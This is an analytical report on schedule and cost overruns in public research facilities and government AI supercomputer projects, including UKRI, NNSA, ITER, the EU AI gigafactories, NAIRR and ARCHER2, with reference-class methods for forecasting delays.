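Britain's Infrastructure Fund, UKRI's main source of money for large research facilities, also gives project teams a reason to cut scope. A project that needs a significantly larger budget has to go through the fund's selection again, competing with other proposals. The National Audit Office found that UKRI had set maximum budgets in 2020, one or two years before it approved the business cases for the John Innes Centre and the research aircraft, and that some projects had little or no contingency. The fund has approved 30 projects at a cost of £2.04 billion, and 24 of them were under way in December 2025.

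UKRI's business case rated the upgrade of the research aircraft, which first flew in 1981, "very low risk". The upgrade was supposed to allow new kinds of atmospheric experiment, but its scope had shrunk considerably by the time the aircraft lost its funding. The new fuel system took up the team's time, the cost of installing a key instrument rose considerably, and the team had to choose which instruments to fit. By December 2025 it had spent £9.5 million on instruments that it no longer planned to install. Others were late for the 2025 research programme, and some experiments never took place. The team did not submit the detailed design of the fuel system to the regulator until that December, more than four years after the business case.

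UKRI abandoned the aircraft partly because it expected support to become more expensive and thought the plane might not be able to fly after 2029. The plane's long period out of service had also weakened the scientific case for keeping it. UKRI believes that about 81% of the instruments from the upgrade could still be used on land or at sea. The project had spent £46 million of its £49 million budget, so a table of cost overruns would show it as £3 million under budget even though UKRI abandoned the aircraft.

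### High-security sites

Testing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon may require secure premises. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains American nuclear weapons, has a long record of building on guarded sites. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) examined NNSA's 16 major projects with approved baselines, each costing at least $100 million. Their combined overrun rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and their combined delay rose from 9 years to 30.

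Two buildings at the Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee account for about 80% of the cost overrun and 40% of the delay. GAO's *Uranium Processing Facility* (2025) reports that in March 2018 NNSA expected the whole facility to cost $6.5 billion and be fully operational by 2026. The facility is nearly $4 billion over that budget and eight years late, so the expected time from 2018 to full operation has doubled from about eight years to about sixteen.

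The 14 projects other than those two buildings account for about 18 years of delay, an average of 15 months each. Seven of the 14 have exceeded, or are expected to exceed, their cost baselines by more than 20%. GAO attributes the overruns to weak project management by the contractors that run the sites, poor work by suppliers, and higher prices for equipment and materials.

Those causes have little to do with secrecy, and many of the buildings handle uranium or plutonium, which a centre for testing AI models would not. It is hard to say how much of the delay security alone would cause. DOE's list of 24 includes six NNSA projects, three of which failed on cost. One that passed, an expansion of digital infrastructure at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, may be the project on the list most similar to an AI facility. It cost $75 million against a baseline of $81 million and met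 its schedule test.

### The portfolios compared

| Portfolio | Projects and period | Baseline | Cost and scope | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | 24 ending in fiscal years 2024–2026 | Approved before construction | 17 of 24 kept their scope within 110% of cost | 11 of 11 short projects and 6 of 12 long ones passed |
| NASA, long record | 53 completed or in final development since 2009 | Set after preliminary design | 30 of 53 stayed below a 15% overrun | No figure for the 53 |
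| NASA, latest audit | 18 in development, January 2026 | Set after preliminary design | $4.7 billion over in total | 14 years late in total |
| NSF | 7 under construction, July 2025 | Cost ceiling set after final design | 7 of 7 within the ceiling, 2 with recent scope cuts | 4 of 7 slipped by 4–27 months from the previous estimate |
| UK Infrastructure Fund | 24 under way, December 2025 | Business case | 14 of 24 reported no major threat to delivery | Included in the same self-assessment |
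| NNSA | 16 with baselines, June 2025 | Originally approved cost and schedule | $4.8 billion over in total | 30 years late in total |

Applying the same test removes some of the differences. If DOE used NASA's 15% threshold and ignored scope, 18 of the 23 projects it didn't cancel would pass, or 78%, compared with 57% at NASA. DOE's rate is still higher, as expected for a portfolio of mostly ordinary buildings. The NSF and British scores can't be converted this way, because the NSF score measures compliance with a ceiling and the British score measures confidence.

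NASA's baselines include reserves of money and time, and NSF's ceilings include contingency. A project counts as over budget only after it has used these up. Adding a typical NASA overrun to a supercomputer estimate that excludes contingency would therefore set the budget too low. British transport uplifts, by contrast, apply to estimates that exclude contingency.

Pooling the six rows would also be a mistake, because some projects would be counted more than once. NNSA is part of DOE, and some of its projects are in both records. Several NASA projects also appear in both audits.

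At NSF, where the rules protect the budget, projects have had much more trouble with schedule than with cost. DOE's longer projects had almost as much trouble with cost as with schedule. Six of the 12 failed the schedule test, and five cost more than 110% of the baseline, including the shaft and one of the oil-reserve projects, which came in at 110.5%. The schedule record matters more for public AI compute because computers have a short working life.

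### Two multinational cases

Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* traces the costs and dates of ITER, the fusion experiment in France. A revised design from 2001 was priced at €5 billion. By 2010, when construction of the buildings began, the estimate had risen to around €15 billion. The reactor was then due to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. That date moved to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. Under the plan announced in 2024, operation starts in 2034, at an additional cost of €5 billion.

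Nobody gives a reliable current total, because the seven members supply much of the machine as finished components, whose cost doesn't pass through a common budget. Europe pays for a little under half of construction, and the European Union's auditors publish a figure for its share. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that this figure has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion.

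ITER's latest delay is nine years or four, depending on the milestone. The 2024 plan moved first operation from 2025 to 2034, but the 2025 plasma would have been a brief test of an incomplete machine. The plan delayed operation at full plasma current by four years, from 2032 to 2036, and the first experiments with real fusion fuel also by four, from 2035 to 2039. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, admitted that earlier planning had been "too optimistic" and that the project could have foreseen some of the manufacturing problems better, according to Science Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*.

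The European Spallation Source (ESS), which 13 countries are building in southern Sweden, will fire protons at a tungsten wheel to release neutrons for studying materials. Construction started in 2014. ESS gives the budget as €1,843 million, of which members supply €550 million in equipment and other contributions.

By 2017 the neutron project was at least €150 million short, but reports differed on which budget the shortfall was in. Science Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip* (2017) described it as an overrun on building the facility and attributed it to the prices of concrete, steel, staff and earthquake insurance. Research Professional News placed the same amount in the "initial operations phase", which was to run from 2019 to 2025. The managers responded by planning to run the proton beam at two megawatts by 2023, a lower power than they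 had first intended.

In December 2021 ESS postponed full operation from late 2025 to late 2027, citing the pandemic and technical problems. The delay would cost about €550 million, of which €400 million was for running the facility in 2026 and 2027. Ignoring inflation, that is an increase of 30% over the construction budget, or 8% without the running costs. ESS said the scope of construction was unchanged, at 15 instruments and an accelerator capable of two megawatts.

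Late in 2025 a dip in the power supply at the European Spallation Source (ESS) damaged the moderator, the component that slows neutrons to a useful speed. The planned replacement had a new design, and engineers hurried to finish it for the last quarter of 2026. According to ESS's *On the Road to Science*, the aim was still to welcome scientists by the end of 2027. ESS now expects the first neutrons in early 2027, and ESS (2026) puts full operation in 2028. Fragneto (2024), in *European Spallation Source update*, dates the start of the initial operations phase to 2019, about eight years before the first neutrons are due.

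ITER and ESS both combine new technology with many member governments, each of which supplies parts from its own industry. A national computer from a single manufacturer shares little of this. They are more relevant to a government considering a joint AI laboratory with a dozen others, particularly if the members want to contribute equipment instead of money.

### What distorts the figures

Revised baselines can hide much of a project's delay. NASA normally sets a new baseline once a project's development cost has grown by 30%, and Congress must reauthorise the project for work to continue. The supersonic aircraft first flew in October 2025, 45 months after its original date and 12 months after its revised one. The equivalent delays for the radar satellite are 34 and 9 months.

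ITER is a more striking case. Its 2024 changes delayed the end of assembly by ten years, to 2035, and the project's closing date by 17 years, to 2059, according to Science Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. In June 2026 the project's governing council praised its execution "under Baseline 2024" (ITER, 2026). A month later World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that engineers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor vessel almost six months ahead of schedule. Both statements are fair, and the new plan gives managers dates they can meet, but only the original baseline helps a funder decide whether to believe a first plan.

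Unfinished projects also make a portfolio look better than it is, because problems tend to appear late. GAO expects new NASA projects to show no overruns in their first year of development, whatever happens to them afterwards. DOE's list has a similar bias because it covers only projects that end within a three-year period, so a very late project is left out until it finishes. The Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant, a nuclear-waste facility in Washington State, has a current cost of $18.5 billion, more than three times that of all 24 listed projects combined. It doesn't affect the score of 17 in 24 because it is still under construction.

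A portfolio's totals can also improve when projects leave it. Orion flew in April 2026 and will drop out of GAO's next NASA audit, along with the supersonic aircraft and the satellite. That will remove more than $4 billion of the $4.7 billion overrun, and two-thirds of the delay, even if the remaining projects don't improve. NSF ended a midscale radar project in August 2025, after a subcontractor had raised its price by about $18 million, and NSF's remaining midscale projects show no cost increases. DOE had spent $23 million on the project it cancelled, against a baseline of $79 million, which a simple calculation of overruns would count as a saving of 71%.

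Much of the data comes from the people whose work it measures. The British score consists entirely of self-reports, and GAO bases its NASA and NSF figures largely on what the agencies tell it. Auditors can check these reports and sometimes disagree with them. NASA had reported no overrun on a new launch tower for its Moon rocket, but GAO's analysis in February 2026 suggested that the contractor's costs could exceed the baseline by more than $100 million. NASA halted the work that month, before the record showed any overrun.

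These four distortions mostly make projects look better than they are, but fame has the opposite effect. A biology building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finished $45,000 below its $167 million baseline, and few people outside the laboratory are likely to know that. ITER has been in the news for decades. A forecaster who chooses past projects from memory will collect too many like ITER and predict overruns that are too large. Leaving out the notorious cases would be just as bad, because it would remove the largest overruns. The remedy is to include every project that meets a fixed rule, as Ansar and colleagues did for dams. ITER may well qualify, but it would count only once, the same as the biology building.

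## The years before the official start date

Even a complete table of overruns leaves out projects that governments never approved, because those projects had no baseline to exceed. For example, the National Audit Office records that by 2021 UKRI and its parent department had commissioned a business case for an exascale computer and then not approved it.

Approved projects can also lose years before their baseline, and overruns don't count that time either. A forecaster can measure the wait from a government's first public commitment to a project, or from an official recommendation to build it if that came earlier, until someone signs a contract. The contract has to be for the computing itself, since a government can prepare a site or hire an operator years before it orders a machine. The full forecast is then

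time to first use = wait for the contract + planned build time × (1 + schedule overrun)

Reference classes of construction projects help estimate only the overrun in the last term. The planned build time here starts at the contract, but most published overruns are measured from approval, which usually comes earlier. Anyone combining the two has to check that they haven't counted the months between approval and contract twice.

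### Britain's exascale computer

- September 2021: the Government Office for Science reviewed Britain's large-scale computing and recommended a published plan for replacing old machines. The government produced one in July 2025.
- March 2023: the independent review of compute recommended that work on an exascale machine start immediately, for completion by 2026.
- October 2023: the government chose Edinburgh as the site.
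- August 2024: a new government cancelled the project.
- June 2025: the Chancellor promised up to £750 million for a replacement, again in Edinburgh. EPCC's *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025) dates the news to 11 June.
- October 2025: UKRI (2025) told suppliers that it would soon invite bids for the hardware.
- May 2026: builders were due on site, according to Stotles, a database of public contracts.
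- July 2026: UKRI (2026) dropped the tender it had planned and declared the £275 million contract exempt from normal procurement law on national security grounds.
- Early 2027: EPCC expects a winning supplier.

If EPCC's date holds, the contract will come just under four years after the 2023 review. The first 17 months went on a proposal that the government cancelled. Ministers promised a replacement ten months later, and preparing and running the purchase will have taken about 20 months more.

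Procurement was therefore the longest single step, but the budget problem did more damage, because the cancellation wiped out the first 17 months of work. The National Audit Office attributes the cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges". Ministers said at the time that their predecessors had promised £800 million for the machine without budgeting for it. If so, a re-elected government would have had to find the money too, and the general election a month before the cancellation may not have been the cause. The choice of site added little delay, since Edinburgh was chosen both times and had already paid for a grid connection.

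The wait is about 20 months if counted from the promise of June 2025, and more than five years if counted from the 2021 review. The 2023 review is the most defensible starting point for an exascale machine, because it set a date and recommended that work begin at once. Ministers could fairly reply that a recommendation from outside experts isn't a promise.

The £750 million is also an announced sum, and only a little over a third of it, UKRI's £275 million, is for the hardware. By early December 2026 the university had a contract with a builder, but UKRI was still choosing a supplier for the computer. The building contract runs to 17 December 2027, and the computer is supposed to start that month. EPCC hopes the building will be finished earlier, and a caption in its *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) gives autumn 2027 as the site's completion date.

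ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before its replacement is switched on. Researchers can't use the new machine until early 2028, so their gap is more like 14 to 16 months. UKRI plans to fill part of it with smaller computers led by Edinburgh, Birmingham, Cambridge and University College London. The University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* gives autumn 2026 as their expected opening and £19.5 million as the investment at Edinburgh. These machines may well keep many projects going, but £19.5 million is too little to buy a national supercomputer.

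### The American research resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a programme to give American researchers access to computing, data and AI models that few universities can afford. Congress asked for a plan in a law that took effect in January 2021, and a task force began work that June. Its final report, published in January 2023, recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year.

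In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, and NSF met the deadline with a small version in January 2024. It could move that quickly because the pilot mostly shared out existing computing. Nvidia pledged $30 million of technology and Microsoft $20 million of computing credits, and federal agencies contributed time on their own machines. According to NSF, the pilot has since supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners.

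The full resource has taken much longer. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish it permanently, in July 2023, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. For fiscal year 2025, the White House requested $30 million for the pilot's second year, about 7% of the annual funding the task force had recommended. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, by GovExec, reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent.

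In 2026 NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to run the programme's operations centre. The centre will train users, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and run the website where researchers apply. NSF's announcement does not state the size of the award or include an order for a computer. NSF is also paying for a large machine in Texas through a separate project with its own budget.

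By the strict measure, the wait for a NAIRR on the recommended scale had reached 46 months by early December 2026, and there was still no contract. If choosing an operator is enough to end the wait, it ended in 2026, after more than three years. By either measure, the delay is mainly due to legislation and funding. The task force was slow, taking 19 months to produce its report, but more than twice that time has since passed without the funding it recommended.

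A change of government did less harm in the United States than in Britain. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NAIRR pilot on his first day in office in January 2025, but the pilot continued, and his AI Action Plan that July gave NAIRR a role in public-private partnerships. Ending the programme would have saved little because it was cheap and its partners had already committed their computing.

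### Europe's gigafactories

The EU uses "AI gigafactory" to mean a computing site much larger than any that Europe's public programmes have built. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI processors each and three with at least 100,000 each. Companies would build and own the sites, and the EU and its member states would buy computing time.

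- February 2025: Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories.
- June 2025: companies and public bodies sent in non-binding expressions of interest. The Commission planned to open the official call in the last quarter of the year, as BeBeez, a financial news site, reported.
- Later, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* put the call at "February 2026 or later".
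- Early 2026: the EU adopted Regulation 2026/150, which allows EuroHPC, its supercomputing body, to support gigafactories.
- July 2026: EuroHPC opened the call on the 30th, with bids due on 12 November.
- October 2026: the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December.
- November 2026: EuroHPC moved the deadline for the four smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027.

Almost 22 months after the first announcement, nobody had signed a contract. Legislation took about half that time. EuroHPC needed a wider legal mandate before it could run the call, and governments used the negotiations to change how it would work. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, adjusted the procurement rules to comply with the EU's general financial regulation. The new approach required EuroHPC and the participating countries to conclude a joint procurement agreement before any call could open.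 Another six months passed between the regulation widening the mandate and the call.

National budgets then delayed the bidding. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the November extension to member states needing time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, countries or other members of EuroHPC must at least match any extra EU contribution to a gigafactory. A European project can therefore be delayed while it waits for many national budgets, whereas the Edinburgh project had to wait for only one.

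Demand from industry is harder to judge. The expressions of interest submitted in 2025 included plans to buy at least three million processors, five times the minimum of 600,000 for all seven sites. Yet Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had extended the deadline after receiving no bids. Bidders often submit at the last moment, and three weeks remained, so the absence of bids was weaker evidence of low demand than it seems. But an expression of interest requires almost nothing, whereas a bidder has to find a site, electricity and several billion euros.

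Some bidders were still looking for sites. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) described a consortium, including Nokia and the telecoms company Telia, that had chosen sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia by mid-November but had none yet in Sweden. Groups in Austria and the Netherlands had expressed interest in 2025, but neither country is among the 18 signatories of the joint agreement listed in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

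The announced €30 billion consists of up to €10 billion of public money and €20 billion that the EU hopes to attract from private investors. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026), the EU would contribute in two phases, with at most €100 million and then €400 million for each smaller site, and at most €200 million and then €800 million for each larger site. For four smaller and three larger sites, that makes €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments would have to at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to €10 billion.

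Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future, a digital policy think tank. The rest depends on an EU budget starting in 2028 that member states have yet to agree on. National commitments are conditional too, because a country whose site loses the competition doesn't have to pay for anyone else's. So of the €30 billion, about 3% was secure EU funding in July 2026, and by early December none was under contract.

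*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) describes a plan to select the winners in early 2027, with operations expected to start within 18 months. Even on that schedule, which is now hard to keep for the smaller sites, more than half of the three and a half years from announcement to operation would pass before construction began.

### Faster approvals

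The review that recommended Britain's exascale machine in March 2023 also recommended a dedicated computing resource for AI research. By November, eight months later, the government had announced £225 million for Isambard-AI in Bristol and named Hewlett Packard Enterprise as its builder. The same department and ministers were responsible for the exascale project. Isambard-AI was much cheaper, which probably helped, and ministers wanted something to announce at the AI Safety Summit that month.

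Isambard-AI also shows why signing the contract matters. When the new government cancelled the exascale machine in 2024, it also withdrew £500 million promised to expand the AI Research Resource. Isambard-AI went ahead because it already had its funding and supplier.

A more recent purchase took about a year to go from promise to contract. In November 2025 the UK government promised to act as first customer for British companies designing AI chips, and set aside up to £100 million. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won the contracts in December 2026. Their systems will go into the AI Research Resource. The speed is encouraging, but the companies still have to deliver new hardware.

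LUMI-AI, the EU machine in Finland for which Bull won the €387 million contract, is an intermediate case. EuroHPC selected the Finnish bid in December 2024 as one of its first "AI factories", computing centres smaller than the gigafactories. At the time, EUbusiness reported that the AI factories would be deployed in 2025–2026. Kelly reported the contract on 1 September 2026, about 21 months after the selection and four months before the end of that period.

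### Set against construction delays

| Project | Clock starts | Contract for the computing | Wait by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | March 2023, recommendation | November 2023, supplier announced | 8 months |
| British AI chips | November 2025, promise | December 2026 | 13 months |
| LUMI-AI | December 2024, selection | September 2026 | 21 months |
| EU gigafactories | February 2025, announcement | None yet | 22 months so far |
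| UK exascale and its replacement | March 2023, recommendation | None yet | 45 months so far |
| NAIRR at full scale | January 2023, recommendation | None yet | 46 months so far |

The median of the three completed waits is 13 months. The median of all six, including the three unfinished ones, is at least 21 months. Leaving out unfinished waits makes approval look faster than it is, just as leaving out unfinished projects makes DOE's construction record look better.

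Construction delays are mostly shorter than the longest of these waits. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late. The NSF projects that slipped were 4 to 27 months late, and the nuclear security projects, excluding the two worst, were late by an average of 15 months. If a computing site is scheduled to take 18 months to build, the 80th percentile of delay is about 12 months based on the transport department's data on buildings and about 25 months based on its small sample of British IT projects.

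This comparison is a little unfair to the approvers, because construction delays count only the time beyond the plan, while the waits include the time any large purchase needs for design and bidding. If we allow a year for that, which is a guess but longer than Isambard-AI needed, Britain's exascale project would have lost about three years before its contract, twice the delay to ARCHER2. The gigafactories would have lost ten months so far, no worse than an ordinary construction delay. The time before the contract is clearly the larger problem for Britain and NAIRR, but it's too early to tell for the EU.

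Some of the waiting may also prevent overruns later, if it is used to test the design. UKRI approved the John Innes Centre and the research aircraft before their designs were mature, and both went badly. In December 2025 it took a similar risk by conditionally approving the National Cryogenic Facility, a project to support quantum technology, on a less mature proposal than usual to avoid delaying it. But little of the delay to the British exascale project or NAIRR is likely to have improved a design. The exascale project went ten months without a public commitment to build anything, and most of the time since the NAIRR report has been spent waiting for Congress.

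Three main cases are too few to estimate a percentile, and they weren't chosen at random. Auditors and journalists wrote about these projects partly because they were large and troubled, so their waits are probably longer than average. The faster cases came from a deliberate search for speed, which biases the sample in the other direction. All six cases are Western, so the sample omits China, which also builds computers with public money. A better reference class would include every public computing project that a government announced in a given year, and follow each one until the government signed a contract or dropped the project.

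Until someone assembles that list, a range is safer than a single figure. A machine that costs a few hundred million pounds or euros, with the money already in the budget, might reach a contract in 8 to 21 months. One that needs a new law, or money from a budget that doesn't exist yet, could easily take two to four years, and its forecast should include some chance that the contract is never signed.

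## How public computers have been delivered

Public computers can take much longer to deliver after the contract is signed than the buyer expects. UKRI (2019) promised that ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer, would be operational from 6 May 2020, but the full machine opened on 22 November 2021. Contracts Finder (2019), the official contracts register, dates the start of the hardware contract to 25 September 2019. UKRI had therefore planned for a little over seven months and needed 26, an overrun of about 250%. Even among the British IT projects in the transport department's data, four in five overran by no more than 140%.

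A base rate can't be estimated from one bad case, so the table below compares ARCHER2 with six other public projects. Frontier in Tennessee, Aurora near Chicago and El Capitan in California are the first three American exascale machines, and JUPITER in Germany is Europe's first. The Leadership-Class Computing Facility is NSF's large machine in Texas.

| Project | Contract | Date first promised | Open for use | Announced cost |
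|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER2 | September 2019 | May 2020 | November 2021 | £42m contract |
| Isambard-AI | October 2023 | Summer 2024 | August 2025 | £225m |
| Frontier | May 2019 | Delivery in 2021 | April 2023 | Over $600m |
| Aurora | April 2015, revised March 2019 | Delivery in 2018, later 2021 | January 2025 | $200m, later over $500m |
| El Capitan | August 2019 | Full production in late 2023 | Dedicated January 2025 | $600m |
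| JUPITER | October 2023 | 2024 | Inaugurated September 2025 | €273m contract |
| Leadership-Class Computing Facility | Construction began after June 2024 | March 2028 | Not complete in July 2025 | $457m ceiling |

None of the six finished machines opened early. Frontier came closest to its promised date, because its cabinets arrived in 2021 as planned, but most researchers couldn't use it until April 2023. American announcements usually give the date the hardware will be delivered, so a government that expects the machine to open on that date will wait an extra year or more, even if the supplier is on time.

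The costs are announced sums, so they can't show overruns, and they cover different things. Research Professional News' *Cray awarded contract to develop £79m ARCHER 2* puts ARCHER2 at nearly twice its contract price, presumably because the £79 million covers more than the supplier's contract. *Isambard-AI*, by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, puts that machine's hardware and data centre at over £200 million, and the total at over £300 million with five to six years of electricity and staff.

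Percentages also make these projects look more different than they were. El Capitan was about a year late on a plan of more than four years, an overrun of roughly a quarter. Isambard-AI was about ten months late on a one-year plan, an overrun of about 80%. ARCHER2, Isambard-AI, El Capitan and JUPITER were all roughly 8 to 18 months late, and Aurora was much later. For a computer with a short planned build, adding a delay in months based on past computers is probably safer than applying a percentage overrun from projects that take years.

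### How governments chose the machines

UKRI bought ARCHER2 through a competition open to any supplier. Bids closed on 3 June 2019, and the contract started less than four months later. UKRI compared the offers using five programs that researchers ran heavily on ARCHER2's predecessor, ARCHER. It estimated that the winning design, from the American manufacturer Cray, would do more than eleven times as much scientific work as ARCHER.

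For Isambard-AI, the government chose a site first, mainly for its readiness. In early July 2023 it asked supercomputing centres whether any could supply space, power and support for a large AI machine within 12 months. Bristol could, because it was already buying a smaller computer, Isambard 3, and had found a car park on a science park with up to 5 megawatts available. It proposed 3,000 processors in mid-July. DSIT called in mid-August, then asked for the largest machine that 5 megawatts would support, and announced the award on 13 September. The university ran a quick competition and signed in mid-October with Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which by then owned Cray.

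The three American exascale laboratories belong to the same department and have bought machines jointly, sharing the work of writing requirements and judging bids. EuroHPC chose JUPITER's host and supplier separately, naming the Jülich research centre as host in June 2022 and signing with a supplier 16 months later.

NSF's facility in Texas went through the agency's process for major projects, with reviews at the conceptual, preliminary and final design stages. GAO notes that this process can take a decade from concept to construction. Bristol's project took about three and a half months from the first enquiry to the contract, partly because of its scale and partly because Bristol already had most of what it needed.

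### From the order to the first users

After the order, the supplier obtains chips and assembles cabinets while the host prepares a building, electricity and cooling. Engineers then install the cabinets, connect them and run acceptance tests, in which the supplier has to show that the machine performs as promised before the buyer takes it over. The machine then opens to users. Different projects were delayed at different stages.

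The first months of ARCHER2's delay came from manufacturing and shipping. In June 2020, a month after the promised opening, UKRI (2020) blamed the pandemic for the delay and expected to start installing a pilot system in mid-July. EPCC's *First phase of ARCHER2 installed at Advanced Computing Facility* (2020) reports that four of the 23 cabinets reached Edinburgh from the factory in Wisconsin in July, and that service was still due to start later in 2020.

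The remaining delay was mostly technical. In May 2021, *EPCC Update and UK Exascale Project* (Parsons, 2021) described the machine as "mostly arrived", but EPCC staff began trying out research programs on the full system only in late June. *New UK National Supercomputing Service* (Smith, 2021) gave "scaling of the operating system" as the main reason for the delay. The pilot had 1,024 nodes (the individual computers that work together in a supercomputer), and the full machine has 5,860. System software that works on the smaller number may fail on the larger one, and nobody can be sure whether it will until most of the cabinets are connected.

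The service's website, ARCHER2 (2021), describes a year's work by HPE and EPCC to investigate faults and improve the software that runs the system, which went from version 1.3 to 1.4, and the software that runs its network, which went from 1.3 to 1.6. The work was greater than these small version changes suggest. This supports the National Audit Office's explanation that advanced hardware and new software needed much more testing than expected. The pandemic delayed the first cabinets, but it does not explain the 16 months between their arrival and the opening of the service.

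UKRI's original plan allowed almost no time for delays. ARCHER2 was to go into the same room as ARCHER, so UKRI intended to switch the old machine off on 18 February 2020 and have the new one running 11 weeks later. It scheduled a 30-day continuous stress test, with limited user access, for after the official start. Reusing the room saved the cost of a building, but a late delivery could have left researchers with neither machine. UKRI avoided that by keeping ARCHER running longer, and users later worked on the four-cabinet pilot.

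According to the *ARCHER 2 Quarterly Report* (2022), staff helped with ARCHER2's formal acceptance trial in mid-November 2021, about a week before the machine opened. A promised fast store built from solid-state memory wasn't ready and became a priority for after the launch, so a forecast based only on the opening date would miss this delay.

HPE delivered the small first phase of Isambard-AI very quickly. It had 168 of the eventual 5,448 processors and was housed in a modular data centre, a set of factory-built units that need only a concrete base and connections to services. The parts arrived on 11 March 2024, workers assembled them in 24 hours, and the computer was running its factory tests on site by 26 March. Planning permission took eight weeks on the science park, compared with at least twice that in the city centre. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues claim that less than four months passed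 between the contract and switching on, but the dates they give for the contract and the first power-up are more than five months apart.

The first phase was useful, although it contained only 3% of the processors. Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer* listed the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, among its users. The other 97% needed a second site and was late. In April 2024 the team expected the full system to be in production by the end of the year. The timeline in the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* puts construction of the main site in mid-2024, installation in early 2025, acceptance in mid-2025 and "real users from August". It gives no reason for the delay. Installation started around the time the full system was supposed to be working, so most of the delay must have come before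 acceptance.

Funding problems have delayed the Leadership-Class Computing Facility more than engineering problems have. In March 2025 Congress set aside $234 million for NSF's large construction projects as emergency spending, which NSF could use only if the president also declared the emergency. He didn't, and the project postponed its major purchases to the following fiscal year. NSF then gave the project $69 million of unspent construction money from earlier years, mainly from Antarctic buildings that NSF had dropped. In July 2025 the project was 27% complete, and its managers raised their estimate of the cost of its remaining risks from $63.4 million to $71.6 million. They didn't expect the postponed purchases to cause serious delay later. The March 2028 completion date includes the project's unused time reserve, so the facility could finish earlier.

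### Do new processors explain the delays?

Machines made from proven parts may arrive close to their promised dates, while those that depend on a first-of-a-kind processor are late. Aurora fits this pattern well. Its 2015 contract relied on a processor that Intel abandoned two years later. The revised 2019 contract relied on a new Intel graphics processor, which was late because Intel had trouble with its manufacturing process. Aurora's last processors were installed in June 2023, and researchers got general access 19 months later.

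JUPITER offers a better comparison because its two sections have the same site, funders and management but were designed for different kinds of processor. The larger section, which provides most of the machine's computing power, uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper, a commercial chip that other centres had already bought. It was running at the inauguration in September 2025. The smaller section was to use Rhea, a new processor designed in Europe, but those chips were not ready. The processor is therefore the most likely cause of the difference.

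ARCHER2 doesn't fit the pattern, because it was 18 months late despite using standard AMD processors, the same ones in the pilot and the full machine. Its new parts were Cray's network and system software. El Capitan doesn't fit either, because it depended on a new AMD chip that combines two kinds of processor in one package, yet it was only about a year late. Its buyers signed with Cray in August 2019 and named the processor seven months later, which gave them more time to see what chipmakers could deliver.

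A broader version of the explanation fits the record better, which is that a project is at risk if the whole machine depends on any part that nobody has yet run at full scale, whether a chip, a network or an operating system. This covers ARCHER2, Aurora and Frontier. Frontier arrived on time with new accelerators and a new version of Cray's network, but then needed more than a year before general use. The explanation also suggests that the same product should become less risky for later buyers. Isambard-AI uses the HPE Cray EX design and the same family of network that caused so much work on ARCHER2, and neither appears in Bristol's account as a source of trouble.

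Even so, Isambard-AI was late despite using a commercial processor and a network that others had already tested. Proven parts seem to remove one large cause of delay but leave the ordinary ones, such as site construction. Seven projects are too few to separate these causes properly, particularly because the machines with the newest processors were also among the largest and most expensive. It seems reasonable to forecast a delay of several months for a machine made from proven parts, and to allow for two years or more if the buyer is the first customer for an essential part. The British AI chips ordered in December 2026 belong in the second group.

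### Electricity

Power has to be considered separately because it doesn't add to the other delays in a simple way. The building, the computer and the grid connection can all progress at once, and the machine can start only when the last of them is ready:

earliest start = the latest of (building ready, computer ready, power ready)

If the computer takes two years and the grid connection takes four, the machine starts after four years. Delivering the computer six months early or a year late would not change that date. When the grid connection takes longer than the computer, the record of computer deliveries can therefore be irrelevant to forecasting when the machine will start.

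The University of Edinburgh removed the risk of waiting for a power connection by paying for a 30-megawatt one before the government had chosen its next supercomputer. The National Audit Office says the new machine could use up to eight times as much electricity as ARCHER2. Its planned start of December 2027 depends on that connection, so the date is weak evidence of how fast Britain could build a similar machine elsewhere. Lawrence Livermore took a similar precaution for El Capitan by nearly doubling the power supply to its computing centre, to 85 megawatts, a year before the first parts of the machine arrived.

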